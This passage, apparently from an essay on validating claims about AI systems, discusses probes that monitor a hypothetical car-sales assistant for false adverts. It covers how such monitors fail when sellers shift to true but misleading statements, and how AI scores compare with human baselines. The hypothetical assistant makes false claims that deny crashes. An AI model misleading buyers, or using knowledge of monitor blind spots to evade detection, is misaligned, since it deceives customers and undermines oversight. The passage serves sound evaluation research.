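The objection holds for claims about performance. If the car company claims only that its probe catches a certain share of false adverts on its site, it needs a fair sample of adverts from the site, but it does not need to show what the probe represents or whether the assistant uses it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a medical system that detected diabetic eye disease in photographs about as well as eye specialists would. That evidence supports using the system for that task, within the conditions tested. Performance claims are also easier to check, because results can be compared with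 a standard, in this case the specialists' diagnoses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that no such established measure exists for properties such as a model's awareness of its situation.

But conditions change, sometimes because of the detector. Sellers who keep getting warnings may switch to true but misleading statements, on which the probe's AUROC is only 0.61. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes usefully complement other classifiers in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, but that handling new kinds of input remains difficult. Knowing what a probe tracks helps predict which changes will make it fail. The company can do without that knowledge only if it keeps testing the probe on recent adverts. The objection also doesn't support claims that the assistant understands or avoids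 something.

### Tests that people would fail

Another objection is that people would fail some of these tests. About a fifth of the college students in Young and Wasserman's experiment treated sameness as a matter of degree when judging mixed displays, as pigeons do, but nobody concludes that those students lack the concept. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies Cameron Buckner's warning about inflated standards to grammar, where a critic might expect near-perfect accuracy from a language model but dismiss people's errors as slips.

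An AI system should not be required to score perfectly, especially in tests of transfer, rivals and use across tasks, because people may not do so either. Its score should be compared with that of people who take the same test under the same conditions. People scored 88 out of 100 on finding the misdescribed part, so the assistant's 84 is a better result than it seems on its own.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. A person and a probe might both classify 90 percent of requests correctly, but if the probe's mistakes are all harmless questions containing the word "kill", rather than scattered, they suggest that the probe relies on that word.

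The objection is weakest against claims about values, because people's failures do not make such a claim true. If the website's human sales staff, given the same target, denied crashes in 43 of 100 adverts, the company could say that its assistant makes false claims about as often as its staff do. It still could not tell the regulator that the assistant avoids misleading buyers.
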